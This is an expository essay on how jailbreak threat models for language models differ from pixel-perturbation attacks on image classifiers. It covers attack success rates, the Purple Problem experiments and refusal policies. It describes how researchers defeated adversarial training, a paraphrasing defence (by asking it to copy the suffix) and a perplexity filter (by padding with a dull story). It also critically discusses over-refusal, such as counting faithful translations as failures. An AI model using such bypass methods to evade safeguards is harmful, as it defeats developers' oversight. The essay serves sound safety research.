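# How jailbreak threat models differ from continuous perturbation threat models

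## Background: image attacks, language models and jailbreaks

Adversarial robustness research studies inputs designed to make a machine learning model fail. For about a decade, most of this work concerned image classifiers, which assign a picture one of a fixed set of labels. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changing a photograph's pixels in a way that a person typically cannot see may change the label given by a classifier that had labeled it correctly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) trace the field's interest in small changes to that result. They prefer to define an adversarial example more broadly, as any input that an attacker designs to make a model err, whether or not it resembles an ordinary input.

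Much of the field has since moved to large language models and jailbreaks, which are inputs a user gives a model to make it produce content that its developer trained or configured it to withhold. Some researchers study both image attacks and jailbreaks, at times with closely related algorithms. But a jailbreak attacker has a different goal and works under different limits, which researchers usually describe in a threat model.

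### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence, because without one nobody can say which experiment would show that the defence fails.

An attack on an image classifier tries to make it output a wrong label. Given a picture of a cat, an untargeted attack succeeds with any label other than "cat", while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, such as "dog". In some applications, only one kind of error may matter. People who defend a malware detector, for example, worry about malicious programs that pass as benign, and may not care about benign programs flagged as malicious.

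The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's weights and can compute with them, to black-box access, where the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, sometimes a limited number of times. Carlini and colleagues want defences to be tested against white-box attackers. Their reason is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which designers assume that the enemy knows the mechanism and keep secret only things like keys, which they can replace after a leak.

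Capability is what the attacker may change, and by how much. It has to be limited, because no defence would survive an attacker who could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, or flip bits in the classifier's weights. The limit also determines which attacks count as breaking a defence. If a defence's designers claim robustness to changes below a certain size on one measure, an attack that is small only on another measure may well be worth publishing, but it does not refute their claim.

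### Small changes to an image

A classifier receives an image x as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images used in much of this research, each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total, and belongs to one of ten classes. The classifier, with parameters θ, computes a score for each possible label. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly those scores fit the correct label y. The loss is near zero when the classifier is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to raise it.

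The Lp norm measures how far x has moved. For a change δ with entries δᵢ it is

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

When p = 2, the Lp distance is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and in the limit the L∞ distance is the size of that change. The Lp ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. An L∞ limit of ε lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than ε.

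On CIFAR-10 the usual ε is 8/255. The denominator comes from the way computers store pictures. A colour value is typically an integer from 0 to 255, although in practice researchers treat it as continuous (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026, *Large Language Models*). When these values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a limit of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight steps in either direction, about 3% of the range, so a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. That leaves up to 17 options for each of 3,072 numbers, or up to about 10^3,780 pictures in a single ball. This is too many to check one by one, so the attacker treats the search as an optimisation problem and looks for the δ that maximises L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

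The standard method for this is projected gradient descent, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made central to the field.

1. Pick a random starting point inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each of the 3,072 numbers, the gradient gives the direction in which a small move would raise the loss, and how steeply.
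3. Move every number by a fixed step α in its loss-raising direction.
4. Project: wherever a number has left the ball, set it back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising or the steps run out.

In symbols, with Π for the projection,

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

The method is called "descent" even though the attacker increases the loss, because it descends on the loss with its sign reversed. Suppose α is two steps, the random start moves the earlier colour value of 100 to 103, and the gradient stays positive. The value moves to 105, 107 and then 109, which is outside the ball, so the projection returns it to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. The attack updates all the other values in the same way at the same time.

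This kind of gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the ball, because the loss surface has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The maxima they found were far apart but had similar loss values, and the loss levelled off after a few steps. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture gave defenders the definite goal of building a network on which this one attack fails.

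Progress towards that aim has been slow. Researchers measure it by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended models at the 8/255 limit, using the same four attacks on each. The most robust model labelled 75.28% of images correctly under attack and 93.6% of unaltered images. The best undefended classifier labels 99.5% of unaltered images correctly, about six points more than the most robust model.

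### How a language model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The most common way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair of symbols into a new symbol. Baptista and colleagues give a toy example with the string "abcababc". The most frequent pair, "ab", becomes a new symbol d, giving "dcddc". Then "dc" becomes e, giving "ede". On a large body of English text, the same procedure turns an alphabet of about a hundred characters into a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, and most common words get their own token. The model then looks up a learned vector for each token and computes with those vectors.

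Given a string of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program that runs the model draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the string and runs the model again on the longer string. This process, called autoregressive generation, ends when the program draws a special end token or the text reaches a maximum length.

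A model thus defines a probability for every possible reply to a prompt. For a prompt x and a reply y made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the formula in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) amounts to a product,

Pr(y | x) = Pr(y₁ | x) · Pr(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · Pr(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

If the three tokens of a reply have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the model gives that exact reply 18% of the time, because the probabilities multiply. Each probability depends on everything before that token, including the model's own earlier tokens, so a different first token can change the probabilities of all later ones.

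The operator can also make the draw more or less random by changing the temperature T. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines T as the number that divides the scores before softmax. If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at T = 1, 62% and 38% at T = 2, and 88% and 12% at T = 0.5. By convention, a temperature of zero means always taking the most likely token. At any higher temperature, the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next.

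### Safety training and jailbreaks

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. They then fine-tune it on examples of requests with good responses, a stage called instruction fine-tuning, so that it answers a question when it might otherwise have added more questions. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse certain categories of request. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the term "restricted behaviors" for whatever a model has learned to avoid through this training, such as aiding a crime or giving out someone's personal details. Many developers also add separate filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

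The training signal usually consists of preferences from people or other AI systems. In one common method, the developer collects two replies to the same prompt, marks one as preferred, and adjusts the weights to make it more probable relative to the other. In another, a reward function scores whole replies and the model learns to produce those that score well. Either way, training changes the distribution over replies but leaves the vocabulary intact, and softmax never assigns a token a probability of exactly zero.

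Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a prompt P, which asks for a restricted behaviour, by submitting a modified prompt P′. Their attacker has black-box access through a chat window, cannot touch the developer's own instructions to the model, and may revise P′ in the light of earlier replies. (Prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else, is a separate attack.)

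Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) give a harmless example in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, where a reply is unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple". They generated 3,552 questions that invite the word and used most of them to fine-tune three small open models, with purple-free replies marked as preferred. When asked what colour red and blue make when mixed, one model answered purple before training and described a colour "intermediate between the two" afterwards. On the held-out questions, the three models avoided the word at most 15% of the time before training and every time after it.

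Kim and colleagues then used white-box access to search for a string of tokens that, when added to the end of a question, would make the reply start with "Purple". The training had made such strings harder to find. For one of the models, the search needed at least 100 tokens and over 500 steps, compared with 20 tokens and 100 steps before the training. The strings also worked on questions not used in the search, and the fine-tuned models avoided the forbidden word at most 3.5% of the time.

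### Attack success rate

Most jailbreak papers report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeds. The name is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the rate counts goals rather than attacks. Each harmful request is one goal, and a judge (a person or, more often, a program) decides whether the attacker has reached it. In the purple experiment, the goals are the 285 test questions, and avoiding the word at most 3.5% of the time corresponds to an attack success rate of at least 96.5%.

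The definition does not specify how many tries the attacker gets at each goal. A one-shot rate allows one reply per request. Other studies draw K replies and count the request as a success if any of them is judged harmful. If each reply has an independent chance p of being harmful, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, which is 0.98 for p = 0.01 and K = 392. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a paper that reported a rate of 0.89 for its own method against Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, and 0.31 for a rival suffix attack. The paper's method drew 392 replies to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the rival had one reply per request. The two rates estimate different quantities, so their difference does not show which attack is better.

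*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares image attacks and jailbreaks by their goals, limits and measures of success. The table adds the inputs and the number of attempts.

| | Standard image attack | Typical jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Input space | Pixel values, treated as continuous | Strings of tokens from a fixed vocabulary |
| Limit on the attacker | Stay within an Lp ball around a given image, for instance 8/255 per colour value | Usually none on the content of the prompt |
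| Goal | A wrong label | A reply with content that the model should withhold |
| Test of success | Compare the output with the correct label | A judge decides whether the reply is harmful |
| Number of attempts | Many steps and restarts per image; one wrong label inside the ball is enough | Varies by study, from one reply per request to the best of hundreds |

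## Robustness around one input versus a rule about every output

A defence against image attacks should keep a classifier's answer fixed while an attacker makes small changes to a picture. A defence against jailbreaks should keep certain content out of a model's replies, whatever the prompt. A model can have either of these mathematical properties without the other.

### The two properties written out

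A classifier f has local robustness on a dataset if,

for every x in the data and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

The formula compares the outputs for an original input and a changed version of it. It does not include the correct label, so a classifier that outputs "cat" for every picture satisfies it. Researchers therefore usually report robust accuracy, which also requires the predicted label to be correct.

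Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the property as a worst case,

δ*(x) = max d( f(x), f(x′) ) over all x′ in C(x),

where C(x) is the set of changed inputs that the attacker may use and d measures how far apart two outputs are. For a classifier, d is 0 if the labels agree and 1 if they differ, so local robustness at x means δ*(x) = 0. Every attack gives a lower bound on δ*(x), since the worst case is at least as bad as anything an attacker has found. An upper bound takes a certificate, which is a proof that covers the whole of C(x).

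For a language model, the property has to cover a whole distribution of replies. Let h(x, y) equal 1 if y is a harmful reply to x, and 0 otherwise. A global output constraint then requires that,

for every string x, Pr[ h(x, y) = 1 ] ≤ τ, where y is a random reply to x.

This formula has no original input or distance, but it does have a tolerance τ. This tolerance cannot be zero for a model that samples from its full distribution, because softmax gives every token, and therefore every harmful text, a nonzero probability. The more people use the model, the smaller τ has to be. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, and so produces one harmful reply a day on average.

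A toy model shows the difference between robustness around one input and a rule about every output. It takes two numbers, a and b, computes the score 3a − b and outputs its sign. At the point (1, 1) the score is 2. If an attacker may change each number by up to ε, the most damaging move is to lower a by ε and raise b by ε, which lowers the score by 4ε. The sign stays positive as long as 4ε is less than 2, so the model is locally robust at (1, 1) for any ε below 0.5.

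A global rule might also require that the score never exceed 10. An exhaustive search of the ball around (1, 1) would find no violation, because the score there stays below 4, but the score at (4, 0) is 12.

A simple repair is to replace every score above 10 with 10. The repaired model obeys the rule at every input, but small input changes can flip the sign of its score as easily as before. At (0.1, 0.2), for instance, the score is 0.1, and changing each input number by 0.03 can make it negative.

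### Why image attacks need a ball

Rando and colleagues use this difference to explain why jailbreak research has no counterpart to the Lp ball. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The right label for an image depends on the image. An attacker who replaces a cat with a dog and gets the label "dog" has not caused an error. Researchers therefore need a limit within which the right label stays the same, and they use the Lp ball as a proxy for visual similarity.
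2. Harmful content is wrong whatever the input.
3. Therefore no limit on the input is meaningful for jailbreaks.

If ε were unlimited, local robustness would require a classifier to give every image the same label, which would make it useless. A global output constraint applies to every input x, yet a useful model could in principle satisfy it.

The conclusion is a little too strong. The premises imply only that researchers do not need a limit to keep the right answer fixed. Researchers might still want one to model what a real attacker can do, or to make results comparable. Rando and colleagues themselves see a drawback in having no limit, since it makes attacks and defences harder to compare. They mention jailbreaks restricted to fixed-length prefixes as a toy problem that the field could have adopted but mostly did not.

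By the same reasoning, the threat model includes attackers who change the model itself. Fine-tuning an image classifier to give wrong labels is trivial and not worth studying, but an attacker who fine-tunes a language model to output withheld instructions may gain something of value, even if the model loses many of its other abilities.

### Content that is harmful only in some contexts

The premise that harmful content is wrong regardless of the input is less secure. Suppose a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. Almost any model that follows instructions will do so, and if h depends only on the reply, this counts as a violation even though the user already had the text. Rando and colleagues discuss this case and call such attacks trivial because they reveal no meaningful new vulnerability. To exclude them, h must also depend on the prompt.

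Translation is a harder case than repetition, because it can bring a text to readers who could not use the original. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, tested nine models on tasks of this kind. They had an uncensored model write harmful texts, kept 1,357 that a moderation classifier flagged, and paired each with nine ordinary tasks, such as translating, summarising or extending it. Averaged over the tasks, the same classifier flagged 35.5% of replies from GPT-5.2 and 38.9% from Gemini-3-Pro, compared with 4.3% from the much older and smaller Llama 3 8B. The average rate was highest for translation, at 51.2%, and was 7.1% for writing new posts on the text's topic.

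Chu and colleagues regard these replies as failures. They cite a professional code that requires human translators to refuse material that could harm the public, such as texts on weapon production, and argue that models should do the same. But a classifier that flags a harmful text will usually flag a faithful translation of it too, so the rates mostly measure how often a model did the task. The flagged translations averaged 4.94 on a five-point scale of how closely a reply rests on the supplied text, so the models added almost nothing of their own. The category with the most flagged replies was graphic violence, which a news agency may have good reasons to translate.

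The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave, distinguishes prohibited from restricted content (OpenAI, 2025). (OpenAI has since reorganised the document.) Prohibited content consists only of sexual content involving minors, and a model must never produce it, even by transforming text that the user supplied. Restricted content includes sensitive personal data and detailed instructions for dangerous activities. A model may produce it only in specific cases where the user supplied the material and wants it transformed. Under this version, then, only prohibited content is wrong whatever the input.

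Even without any supplied text, the same information can be acceptable under one request and unacceptable under another. OpenAI wants its models to refuse to give tips on getting away with shoplifting, but to tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for. A thief could use that answer too. The company calls this "not ideal" and treats any resulting theft as misuse by a person, not misbehaviour by the model. A function h whose only input was the list of methods could not reproduce this policy.

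If harm depends on the prompt, the case for dropping the perturbation ball is weaker but still holds. The global constraint still covers every x and needs no original input, provided that somebody can evaluate h(x, y) for any prompt and reply. Image researchers had no equivalent. With a function g that returned the right label for any picture, they could have required f(x) = g(x) everywhere and dropped the ball. The ball made g unnecessary because they could assume that a tiny change leaves the original label correct. Jailbreak researchers do not have a perfect h either. They rely on judges that can be wrong, so they face a version of the problem that the ball let image researchers avoid.

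### Does ignoring context make the problem easier?

Some researchers expect jailbreaks to be easier to prevent than image attacks. Rando and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with an image classifier that has to output "guacamole" for pictures of guacamole but never for pictures of cats, so it has to get the context right every time. By this reasoning, a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, such as instructions for building explosives, whatever the context.

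Instructions for making explosives are recognisable on their own, whereas nobody can tell that the label "guacamole" is an error without looking at the picture. Schwinn and colleagues count this among the new opportunities for defenders, because a second program can read a model's reply and block it. Such filters were no use when the output was a bare label, but they have had strong results in practice with language models. The cap on the toy model's score works in the same way, since it enforces the rule without using a and b.

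Rando and colleagues reply that "never" is hard to define and test, because there are many ways to express the same knowledge and an attacker can split a harmful task into harmless questions. They are also sceptical of defences that look in the model's internal activations for signs of a coming harmful reply. Later attacks got past similar methods for detecting adversarial images.

Both sides can be right because they are discussing different rules. The optimists' argument works for outputs that a program can recognise exactly, while the reply concerns rules about meaning, for which no such program exists. One can find out how much of the difficulty comes from meaning by studying a rule that doesn't depend on it and seeing how much difficulty remains.

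### The Purple Problem

In 2024, Kim and colleagues introduced the Purple Problem, in which a model must never output the word "purple". They divide every defence into a definition of unsafe output and the enforcement of that definition. Let D* be the set of replies that are actually unsafe, and D̂ the set that the defender's definition counts as unsafe. An attacker can exploit a gap in the definition by getting a reply that is in D* but not in D̂, or exploit weak enforcement by getting a reply that the definition clearly forbids. With a real notion of harm, it is often unclear which of these has happened. In the Purple Problem, a reply is unsafe exactly when it contains the word, so D̂ and D* are identical and every failure is a failure of enforcement.

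Fine-tuning alone had left the three models open to suffixes, the optimised strings that an attacker adds to a question. Kim and colleagues then tried adversarial training, a standard remedy from image research in which the defender trains the model on attacks. They generated ten suffixes, appended them at random to half of the training questions and continued the fine-tuning. The models now avoided the word on every test question, even with ten suffixes not used in training. But those suffixes had been optimised against the models as they were before this extra training. When Kim and colleagues ran the search again on the retrained models, the rate at which the models avoided the word fell to between 0% and 8.7%. For one of the three, they first had to leave out the usual chat formatting. In one case the search took 2,300 steps and a suffix of 300 tokens, three times as long as before.

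Three further defences work on the prompt before the model answers. The first has another model paraphrase the prompt to try to destroy the suffix. The second puts examples of refusals before the prompt. The third rejects prompts with high perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, because optimised suffixes tend to look like gibberish. The table gives the share of test questions on which the system avoided the word, as a range over the three models.

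| Defence, added to fine-tuning | Suffixes made without regard to the defence | Attack designed against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 100% | 0% to 8.7% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 99.6% to 100% | 10.2% to 37.5% |
| Examples of refusals | 0% to 100% | 0% to 6.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 0% to 24.2% |

The attacks in the last column were simple. The researchers got past the paraphraser by asking it to copy the suffix unchanged. They got past the perplexity filter by putting several copies of a dull story about grocery shopping in front of the question, which lowered the perplexity of the whole prompt below that of ordinary questions.

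A program that withholds any reply containing the word would have stopped every attack in the table. The optimists are therefore right that context does not matter for a rule about a string, but only if the defender checks the output. Fine-tuning and prompt filters instead try to anticipate which inputs will lead to a violation, and there are far too many possible inputs for that.

Kim and colleagues also showed that existing safety benchmarks can be beaten in the same way. One benchmark counted a reply as toxic if Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, gave it more than 0.5. Five models had toxicity rates between 32% and 92.1%. The researchers used the same scorer as a filter, replacing every reply above 0.5 with an apology, and all five rates fell to zero. The models' scores on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, did not change. This result doesn't show whether the scorer judges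 toxicity correctly, because the benchmark and the filter share all its mistakes.

Those mistakes can be large. When the researchers filtered one model's answers with the classifier from HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak benchmark, the classifier rejected 64.3% of the answers to the reading questions, and the model's score fell from 51.7% to 16.8%. Enforcing this definition perfectly would have made the model nearly useless for a harmless task.

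The purple rule has a gap if it is meant to cover more than the word itself. The fine-tuned model obeyed the rule by describing the mixture of red and blue without naming it, but anyone who knows colours still got the answer. The filter would have let a dangerous secret through in the same way.

Schwinn and colleagues nonetheless want more research on objectives of this simple kind, so that a failed attack or defence has one possible explanation instead of several. They suggest, for example, training a model to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists, and could measure how close an optimiser comes to finding it without having to judge harm. They also discuss the objection that progress on a simple problem may not carry over. Image defences that did well inside Lp balls could still fail when the colours or weather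 in a picture changed.

### One refusal and the distribution behind it

Suppose a defender has settled on a definition h and wants to know whether a model satisfies the constraint for a single prompt x. The simplest test is to submit x and read the reply. If the reply is harmful and τ is tiny, the model has very probably failed, but the defender learns very little from a refusal.

Suppose a model begins its reply with a refusing word 70% of the time and a compliant word 30% of the time. The reply is harmful in 90% of cases after a compliant opening and in 1% after a refusing one. The probability of harm is then 0.3 · 0.9 + 0.7 · 0.01, or about 28%. A tester who uses greedy decoding (a temperature of zero) would always see a reply that opens with the refusing word and is probably a refusal.

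Random draws are more informative, but only in large numbers. If a defender draws n replies and all are harmless, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of harm is about 3/n. Supporting a τ of one in ten thousand would therefore take about 30,000 replies to the same prompt, all of them harmless. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing each prompt with a single reply misclassifies 7.6% of prompts.

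Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests, without using a jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests with greedy decoding, but to 74.0% of them at least once in 10,000 random samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The judge may have inflated these numbers, because wrongly flagging one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm on 63% of requests. But the same judge scored both models, and Olmo's low figure suggests that such false alarms do not explain most of Llama's result.

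Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, approach the distribution more directly. They define the harmful reachability of a prompt as the total probability of all harmful continuations up to a length of L tokens,

H_L(x) = Σ Pr(y | x), summed over all y of length L with h(x, y) = 1.

Nobody can compute this sum in full, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 4 × 10³⁷ continuations of just eight tokens. Kapoor and colleagues instead build a tree of likely continuations. At each of eight steps, they keep the most probable tokens until these cover 99% of the probability, up to a maximum of two tokens, which leaves at most 256 continuations. A language model classifies each one, and the researchers add up the probabilities of those it labels harmful.

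They applied the method to four small open models and 100 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, all four models had an attack success rate of 0%. Their harmful reachability was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. The highest value is about a hundred times the lowest, even though the models look equally safe in a one-reply test.

These numbers have two limits. Eight tokens are enough for the opening of an answer but not for a set of instructions, so the judge is in effect predicting where a reply is heading. These predictions have some value. When the researchers drew 100 replies to each of 540 prompts and had another classifier judge them, the rank correlation between its judgments and reachability was between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the model. The second limit matters more for a global constraint. The tree leaves out the less likely continuations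 and the method counts none of them as harmful, so even with a perfect judge the result would be a lower bound on H₈. A high value can therefore show that a model breaks the rule, but a value as low as 0.002 doesn't establish that the true probability is below any τ.

Angell and colleagues estimate the whole probability, including its unlikely parts, by importance sampling. They shift the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often, and draw k replies from that version. If p is the probability of a reply under the original model and q its probability under the unsafe one, the estimate is

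(1/k) Σ ( p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x) ) · h(x, yᵢ).

If the unsafe version produces a harmful reply a hundred times as often as the original does, that reply counts as one hundredth of a harmful reply. With 500 draws, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in ten thousand. It requires access to the model's weights, and as with any such estimate, the judge's errors affect the result.

All this concerns a single prompt, but the constraint must hold for every string x. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. Deliberate attacks can even reverse the models' ranking. Kapoor and colleagues put the requests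 into 18 known jailbreak templates and took the highest reachability over the templates. Mistral-7B, the worst of the four models on plain requests, scored 0.782, while the two Qwen models scored worse, at about 0.91.

One way to estimate the risk from untested prompts is to treat them as random draws. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose probability of harm is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. With F(τ) = 0.999 and a thousand prompts, that chance is 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their reworded requests and predicted the worst cases among the other 70% fairly accurately. The formula assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. That may be reasonable for ordinary users, but an attacker will look for the prompts that a random sample is least likely to contain.

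## Which requests a model should refuse

All of these estimates depend on h, the function that marks a reply as harmful, and somebody has to decide which replies count as harmful. In image research, people rarely argued about labels such as whether a picture in CIFAR-10 shows a frog or a truck. A jailbreak benchmark, however, is a list of requests that its makers think a model should refuse. A developer who disagrees with part of the list will train a model that scores badly on it by design.

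### What developers agree and disagree on

Developers agree most about refusing to help with weapons of mass destruction and the sexual abuse of children. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) treats help with either as crossing a "red line" that applies to every use of the company's models. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (January 2026) also treats both as absolute limits. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app rule out guides to building weapons and content that sexualises children. All three companies' models should therefore refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen from a tiny sample.

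The companies' rules differ more on explicit sex scenes between two adults. OpenAI's 2025 rules barred its models from writing erotica except in appropriate contexts such as art or science. But OpenAI reported that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode", and that it was exploring how to offer one. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy banned sexually explicit content outright. Google told Gemini to avoid erotic content but took artistic and educational purposes into account.

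OpenAI's rules also differ in who can override them. The rule against giving instructions for weapons is a "root" rule, which nobody can override in a conversation. The erotica rule has "system" authority, so OpenAI can change it for a particular product or age group, but outside developers and users cannot. Rules below that level are defaults that developers or users may change. If OpenAI turned on an adult mode, the same explicit story would stop being a violation, even if the model's weights hadn't changed.

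In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is minimising harm, which means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change.

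The reorganisation seems to have changed little about what a model should refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the same red lines and essentially the same order of authority. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Anyone who builds a benchmark from the document needs guidance on those cases.

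Copyright and politics are further areas of disagreement. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI told models not to reproduce the lyrics of a copyrighted song, but to offer an analysis of its themes. Schwinn and colleagues point out that some other models have no explicit constraint against copying existing text or code, and may do so in ordinary use. On politics, OpenAI allowed models to write a candidate a persuasive speech for a general audience, but not a letter that exploits a particular neighbour's insecurities. Other developers could reasonably draw this line elsewhere, since campaigns have always adapted their messages to their audiences.

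### Dual-use requests

Many requests about computer security and biology are dual-use, meaning the answer could help both legitimate and malicious users. For example, a description of a software flaw helps an administrator fix it and an intruder exploit it. A developer who doesn't know who is asking has to choose one policy for everyone who might send the request.

Suppose a share p of the people asking would misuse the answer, each causing additional harm H, while everyone else gets a benefit B. On a simple cost-benefit view, the model should answer if

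(1 − p) · B > p · H.

If one person in a thousand is malicious, the model should answer as long as the harm from one misuse is less than 999 times the benefit to one legitimate user. This may well hold for a question about a common software flaw, but it probably doesn't for a method of growing a pathogen, where one misuse could kill a great many people. The harm should include only what the person could not have done without the model. Nobody knows that harm or the share of malicious users precisely, so two developers who accept the same formula can arrive at different policies.

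A developer can also lower p by checking who is asking. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company introduced two levels of access for approved security defenders in August 2026, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for work that a system's owner has explicitly authorised. The same request can be acceptable from one account and not from another, so a benchmark run from an ordinary account tests only the policy for ordinary users.

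Sometimes the policy depends on what the user reveals about their purpose. OpenAI's 2025 rules include two requests about a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should refuse a user who wants to build the bomb and asks for its volume in order to buy enough explosives, but it should work out the volume for a user who simply asks what it is. The answer is about 4.19 cubic metres in both cases, and anyone who knows the formula for a sphere can calculate it. OpenAI justifies the refusal by saying that helping someone who has announced an illicit purpose would implicitly endorse that purpose.

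An attacker can easily exploit this by leaving out the purpose. By Wei and colleagues' definition, that is a successful jailbreak, because the modified prompt produced the number that the original did not. Under OpenAI's policy, however, the model made no mistake, since it should answer the reworded question. OpenAI also forbids the obvious countermeasure of having the model ask users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse.

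### Partial answers

A model can also answer part of a request and leave out the dangerous part. In the 2025 document, OpenAI recommends this for information that has both harmful and legitimate uses. A model asked about making methamphetamine may describe the drug's chemistry in general terms and explain its dangers, but should not give quantities, temperatures or durations. A model asked for a steamy story about two people on a train should write one without explicit detail. If someone asks for help forging a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, the model should decline but offer to explain how to appeal a decision. OpenAI counts a bare refusal of the forgery request as a violation of its rules.

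The compromise can leave honest users with less help than they asked for. In one example from the same document, a 41-year-old father of two daughters is thinking of voting for a certain candidate and asks the model to change his mind. OpenAI wants the model to give him information and the general arguments for the other side, but not persuasion tailored to him. Otherwise anyone could get round the ban on targeted persuasion by sending exactly the same message while pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

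Partial answers are awkward to score because h is either 0 or 1. Rando and colleagues report that many automated judges count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 requests and answers the other 30 with a safe overview. The attack success rate under such a judge would be 30%, even though no attacker got anything useful. A model that refused all 100 would score 0% and look safer, although it would be less helpful.

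A judge could instead grade harm on a scale from 0 to 1, but the average of these grades can mislead too. Ten replies graded 0.1 have the same average as one reply graded 1 and nine graded 0. In the first case the attacker may have ten vague overviews, and in the second a complete set of instructions. Researchers who use graded scores therefore need to report both the average and the number of seriously harmful replies.

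### Disagreement about harm, and over-refusal

People may disagree for two reasons about whether a reply is harmful. First, they may not know whether the content would work. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts have trouble judging whether instructions for building a bomb describe a usable design. More expertise would help with this. Second, people may agree about what a reply would let someone do but disagree about whether a model should provide it. Schwinn and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to differences in culture and personal values, which expertise will not remove.

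Either kind of disagreement can change a benchmark result considerably. Suppose three raters read 100 replies. They all call 20 harmful and 60 harmless, and they split over the other 20. The attack success rate is 20% if a reply counts as harmful only when the raters are unanimous, and 40% if one vote is enough. A majority vote can give any rate from 20% to 40%, depending on how the raters split. An image benchmark with labels this uncertain would hardly be usable for comparing classifiers that differ by a few points.

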